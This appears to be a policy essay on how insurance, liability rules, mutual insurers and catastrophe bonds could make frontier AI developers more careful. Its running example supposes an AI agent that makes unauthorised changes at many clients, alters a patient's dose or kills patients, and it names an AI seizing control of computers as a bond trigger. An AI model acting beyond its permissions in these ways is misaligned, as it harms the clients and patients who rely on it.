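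A low limit weakens the incentive. With the $300 million policy above, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payments by only $1.8 million a year. It would also reduce the developer's own expected payments, but if the developer and its insurer together can pay only $1 billion, the total saving is $6 million a year, still far less than the precaution costs.

Finally, the insurer may be unable to see whether the developer has taken the precaution. If half of all similar developers take it, an insurer that can't tell them apart might charge each $28 million. The careful developer spends $20 million more than the careless one but gets no discount. Full insurance at a flat price is worse for safety than no insurance, because it removes the small incentive an uninsured developer has. A deductible would restore some of that incentive, but raising it above $1 billion would add none for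 a developer that can pay only $1 billion.

### The AI exclusions of 2026

Since 1 January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which most businesses carry to cover injuries and damage to others. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for the industry, published the wording as optional additions. One version excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation, while another excludes only harms such as defamation.

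CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Some insurers wrote their own wording, such as W.R. Berkley, whose proposal would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a hospital could lose its cover because a family alleged that an AI agent had changed a patient's dose, even if a nurse had made the mistake.

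An approved exclusion limits coverage only once the insurer adds it to a policy. AIG, for example, obtained permission for an exclusion but told regulators it had no current plans to use it. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI. A month later, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) found a divided market with no clear standard. The filings are therefore better evidence of what insurers are preparing to do than of how much coverage businesses have already lost.

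Policies that don't mention AI probably cover much of the harm it causes, but they do little to improve safety. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which said in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks. A careful hospital then pays the same premium as a careless one. Insurers can also withdraw this cover suddenly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and major building projects stalled because lenders required that cover.

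A table that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This overstates the gap, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a particular loss, and employment insurance, for example, isn't expected to cover a patent dispute. Injuries and property damage from faulty AI were still insurable under general and product liability policies. Those policies would matter most to the three families in the example, but the new standard wording lets insurers remove that cover.

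John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by placing cover, so Doyle has an interest in keeping it available, but his warning is reasonable. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) also expects disputes over the new wording. If an AI agent drafts a prescription, a doctor signs it without reading it and the patient dies, the insurer and the hospital could argue for years about whether AI caused the death.

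Exclusions also give businesses no guidance on how to use AI safely. If an insurer covers only hospitals with an approval step, every hospital has a reason to adopt one. An insurer that refuses to cover AI at all treats careful hospitals no differently from careless ones. CSIS describes this as regulating by withdrawal.

### What specialist insurers sell

Some insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. CSIS reports that the specialist insurer CFC added such cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Underwriters at Beazley, another specialist, ask customers structured questions about how they manage AI. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, after evaluating the tool. This approach comes closest to solving the problem that insurers can't see a developer's precautions, because Munich Re doesn't have to rely on the developer's word.

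These policies usually pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would cover the average client in the example, which loses about $8 million. But an insurer that sold policies to all 500 clients would face claims of almost $4 billion at once. It could protect itself by limiting how many of its customers use the same model, but according to CSIS, insurers often don't know which models their customers use.

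CSIS argues that AI fails some of insurers' usual tests of whether a risk is insurable, partly because the losses vary so much. It compares the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement. The comparison is misleading, because Anthropic's case was about pirated books, not a model's mistake. An insurer could price copyright claims, chatbot errors and rogue agents separately, as it does fire and theft. It would be harder to price the risk from an agent whose worst failure may look nothing like its ordinary ones.

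### How the largest developers cover themselves

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Semafor noted that the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Even $300 million would pay for 7.5% of the loss in the example case.

Anthropic has disclosed more, because companies have to describe their risks before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. In *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, Zeballos-Roig (2026) quotes the company's warning that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that, according to the filing, even the whole insurance industry may lack the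 money or expertise to cover catastrophic losses from AI. Companies tend to list even remote risks in these documents, so the warning doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the limits of insurance, because Anthropic has tried to buy it.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the filing also shows insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion settlement. Sellers adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are unlimited promises to cover certain claims against others. These make its possible losses harder for an insurer to estimate.

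Anthropic can pay for large losses without insurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion on hand. A $4 billion loss would take about 3% of that, so Anthropic would already have good reason to buy the $20 million precaution, and insurance might only weaken the incentive. But Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. A company may spend the money it has today before victims win in court, and that money may not be enough for a much larger disaster.

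Large companies often insure themselves through a subsidiary called a captive. CSIS reports that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored the idea. A captive can help victims if the law requires it to hold reserves that the parent can't spend on computing. It does little to make the parent careful, because the parent controls the company that is supposed to inspect it and set its premium.

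### The case that insurers improve safety

Optimists argue mainly that insurers will make developers more careful because insurers want to avoid paying claims. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives historical examples. Fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick, and car insurers paid for crash-test ratings and lobbied for airbags. After laws in the 1910s made employers liable for workplace injuries, insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices were improving anyway, so insurers didn't cause the whole drop, but their engineers probably helped.

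Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but began the research before taking that job. The fuller version, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurance makes a company more careful than liability alone would, even though insured companies tend to take more risks.

The company must have had too little reason to be careful in the first place. If customers can easily see that a product is dangerous and stop buying it, the market already punishes the maker and an insurer adds little. Insurance can do much more where a company might cause a rare disaster that hurts strangers. Frontier AI developers fit this description for several reasons:

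- They may be unable to pay for the worst harm they cause.
- They are racing each other for a very large market.
- A company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals.
- One company's accident could turn the public against all of them.
- Young companies often underestimate rare dangers.

The insurer must also have the means and the incentive to reduce the risk. It can inspect the developer, charge more for dangerous practices, refuse cover, or make the developer pay part of each loss. Whether it does so depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on competition. An insurer that demands a thorough inspection may lose the developer to a rival that requires only a short form. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers, that covers a few major developers for catastrophes. This probably won't happen without a law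 requiring it.

Trout thinks even crude premiums would help. Suppose the insurer in the example can't observe the precaution and charges $80,000 a year for each client that uses the agent. The developer gets no discount for being careful, but each new client raises its premium, so it has a reason to limit how widely it deploys a risky agent. That reduces the total harm but doesn't make the agent safer for the clients who use it.

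Insurers may also be better at estimating rare disasters than their lack of data suggests. According to Trout, nuclear insurers by the 1970s put the yearly chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor, which proved roughly right. A government report from the period had estimated one in 20,000. But reactors changed slowly and their insurers could inspect each one, whereas an AI developer may replace its model several times before an insurer has understood the first version. Trout replies that insurers can test a live AI system quite cheaply, while nobody can test a reactor meltdown. Such testing would help with frequent faults, but measuring the rate of a failure that happens once in a century would take an enormous number of tests.

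### The evidence from cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers tried to make their clients more careful about cybersecurity and mostly failed. Insurers have sold cover against hacking for more than two decades, and the risk resembles AI risk in many ways. It changes quickly, victims often keep incidents secret, and many businesses rely on the same few suppliers.

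Insurers didn't know how often cyberattacks happened because most companies had no duty to report them. They were also slow to anticipate new kinds of attack. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. When ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Many relied on long questionnaires, in which they might ask whether a company encrypted its data but not whether it had done so properly. They then set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so spending more on security often didn't lower its premium. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers kept using questionnaires partly because customers and brokers disliked more intrusive checks.

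Even insurers who wanted to demand better security often didn't know what worked. After an attack, the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because a victim might use the record in court. This reduced what the company owed without making the next attack less likely, and it deprived insurers of evidence about which safeguards worked.

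Trout accepts much of this history but says cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require certain safeguards, such as a second proof of identity at login. Cyber insurance has also become profitable, which Trout takes as a sign that insurers can now price the risk well overall.

Profit is weak evidence of safety, because an insurer can make money from dangerous customers by charging them enough. A better test would compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar companies that had no insurance, or whose insurers demanded less of them. Neither side offers such a comparison. For now, the record of cyber insurance supports Schwarcz and Wolff on what happens when insurers compete for customers and know little about them. It doesn't show how a specialised insurer with full access to a few AI developers would perform.

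The two sides also agree more than their titles suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could handle self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to produce good data. Both sides want AI companies to disclose more about their safeguards and incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer to start with disclosure, and they praise California's SB 53 for relying on transparency and capping fines at $1 million. Trout would add insurance and clearer liability. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, which would help insurers set premiums even if Congress never required insurance.

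### Why insurance needs liability behind it

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes. If the law gave the developer in the example full immunity, its insurer would expect to pay no claims and would charge almost nothing for a policy. The developer would then save no money by taking the precaution. Requiring it to carry $4 billion of cover would not improve safety or help the victims.

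Partial liability has a similar effect. If victims who deserve to win in court do so only half the time, the precaution reduces expected claims by $12 million instead of $24 million and is no longer worth buying. If contracts cap what each client can recover at $100,000, the developer owes $140 million in total, and the precaution saves its insurer only $840,000 a year.

Unclear liability also gives insurers a reason to spend on lawyers. If the developer can escape a $4 billion claim by showing it was not negligent, an insurer may gain more from a strong legal defence than from a safer agent. This is another reason for the strict liability that Trout recommends for catastrophes. Under strict liability, the insurer could reduce its losses mainly by preventing the harm, though it could still argue about whether the AI caused it.

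When the developer isn't liable, the clients' own insurers may still put some pressure on it. An insurer that covers many of the 500 clients could lose a lot from one faulty agent, so it could refuse to cover any client that uses the agent without the precaution. This works only if the insurer knows the precaution exists and the clients can switch to another agent.

### Compulsory minimum cover

Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some of the harms it causes. They compare the insurance to car insurance, which ensures that victims receive at least some money even when the driver has little. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require liability insurance for AI developers, on the model of nuclear power.

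The size of the minimum matters a lot. Suppose a law required every AI company to carry $10 million of cover. Insurers could sell these policies after a short questionnaire, and the precaution in the example would reduce expected claims on each policy by only $60,000 a year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a broad, shallow and permissive requirement is worse than a narrow one that makes a few major developers carry a large amount of cover for catastrophes and bars them from using a captive.

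Under strict liability, the precaution in the example is worth its cost only if the developer and its insurer together stand to lose at least about $3.3 billion. A legislature should therefore base the minimum on how much harm a system could do rather than on what insurers already sell. If it chose $300 million because that is the largest policy on the market, victims would get a little more money, but the developer would still skip the precaution.

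A high minimum would also force a developer that can't find an insurer to stop. That might be right for a very dangerous system, but insurers may also refuse because they don't understand a system, or because a small developer's business isn't worth the effort of inspecting it. Google could afford a large policy more easily than the mid-sized developer in the example, so the rule could leave the market to a few very large companies. Trout suggests that the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting company. American Nuclear Insurers already does this for some nuclear risks. Trout expects higher premiums and worse relations with developers under this arrangement than if the developers set up their own insurer.

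For catastrophes too large to insure, Weil and colleagues would rely on punitive damages after near misses. These cases might also give insurers better data. If the developer in the example has a small failure every two years, and the precaution prevents 60% of them, an insurer should see about five in ten years without the precaution and two with it. That is still a small sample, but the insurer would learn more from it than from waiting for a disaster that occurs once a century. However, some states, including California and New York, don't allow insurance to pay punitive damages. A developer there would have to pay them itself, which preserves the incentive only as long as it has the money.

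### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout favours a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. As in Friedman's proposal, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters and so would want them to be careful. The mutual could also pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund. Unlike a captive, it would have several owners, none of which could control its board alone. Nuclear power companies already insure some of their own losses through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

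A small mutual would struggle to build up enough money. If five developers with the same risk as the one in the example each paid $40 million a year, the mutual would need 20 years to save $4 billion. There would be a 63% chance that at least one of them had a disaster in that time. The mutual would therefore need money from its members at the start, reinsurance, or the right to demand more from members after a loss.

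Inspections would raise the same worries about trade secrets and competition law as Friedman's proposal. Independent staff forbidden to share members' secrets could reduce the worry about trade secrets. According to Trout, competition law is less of an obstacle than it might seem because a 1945 federal law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, protects insurers from much of it. The act does not protect boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily shut out a new competitor and would need published safety standards to justify turning a developer away.

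Members might also agree to keep the mutual's standards low, since this saves them all money and strangers bear much of the harm. Strict liability and a high compulsory minimum of cover would make this less attractive, because members would have to pay for each other's carelessness. Without a legal requirement, the riskiest developer could decline to join.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers won't. Insurers and reinsurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes on to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a version for AI.

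The developer sets up a separate company to sell catastrophe bonds. Investors' money stays in that company, in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurs, some or all of the money pays for the harm and the investors lose it. If no such catastrophe occurs before the bond expires, they get their money back. Victims don't have to worry about whether the investors can pay, because the money is already in the company.

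Hedge funds and funds that specialise in insurance risks are the likely buyers. They can afford to lose the whole investment, but they will want a high return. Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand a coupon of 10% to 14%. They think five large developers might each spend about $10 million a year on the bonds, which would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds at first. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if participation widened and rules required the bonds.

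AI bonds have a disadvantage compared with hurricane bonds. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably make AI companies' shares fall just as bondholders lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks.

The bond needs a trigger, a rule that decides when it pays. Each type has a drawback:

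| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages against the developer | Matches actual liability | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event occurs, such as an AI taking control of computers | Can pay within days | May miss a real disaster or respond to a harmless event |
| AI losses across the industry pass a threshold | Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

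In the example, a bond might pay if the agent made unauthorised changes at more than 100 clients in a week. It would pay quickly in this case, but nothing if the agent killed three people at a single hospital. Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers, so that a measurable event moves the money into a protected account and a court decision releases it. That would secure the money early, though victims would still have to wait for it.

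To reward safety, the coupon would depend partly on an independent index of each developer's practices. The incentive could be strong, because investors demand several times the expected loss. If they used the same formula for a $500 million bond on the example developer, the coupon would be $25 million to $35 million a year without the precaution and $10 million to $14 million with it. The precaution would save $15 million to $21 million a year, almost enough to pay for itself, even though the bond covers only an eighth of the loss.

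This works only if the index detects the precaution. Bondholders, unlike an insurer, have no staff inside the developer, so they depend on the organisation that compiles the index. If developers chose and paid that organisation, it would face the same pressures as a private certifier. The organisation would also have to measure safety well enough to justify a difference of millions of dollars a year, which no evaluator can yet do reliably for rare failures.

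Reti and Weil think even a failed sale would suggest that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators assume. It might, but investors also avoid risks they don't understand, so a regulator couldn't tell from the lack of buyers whether investors feared the system or didn't know how to price the risk.
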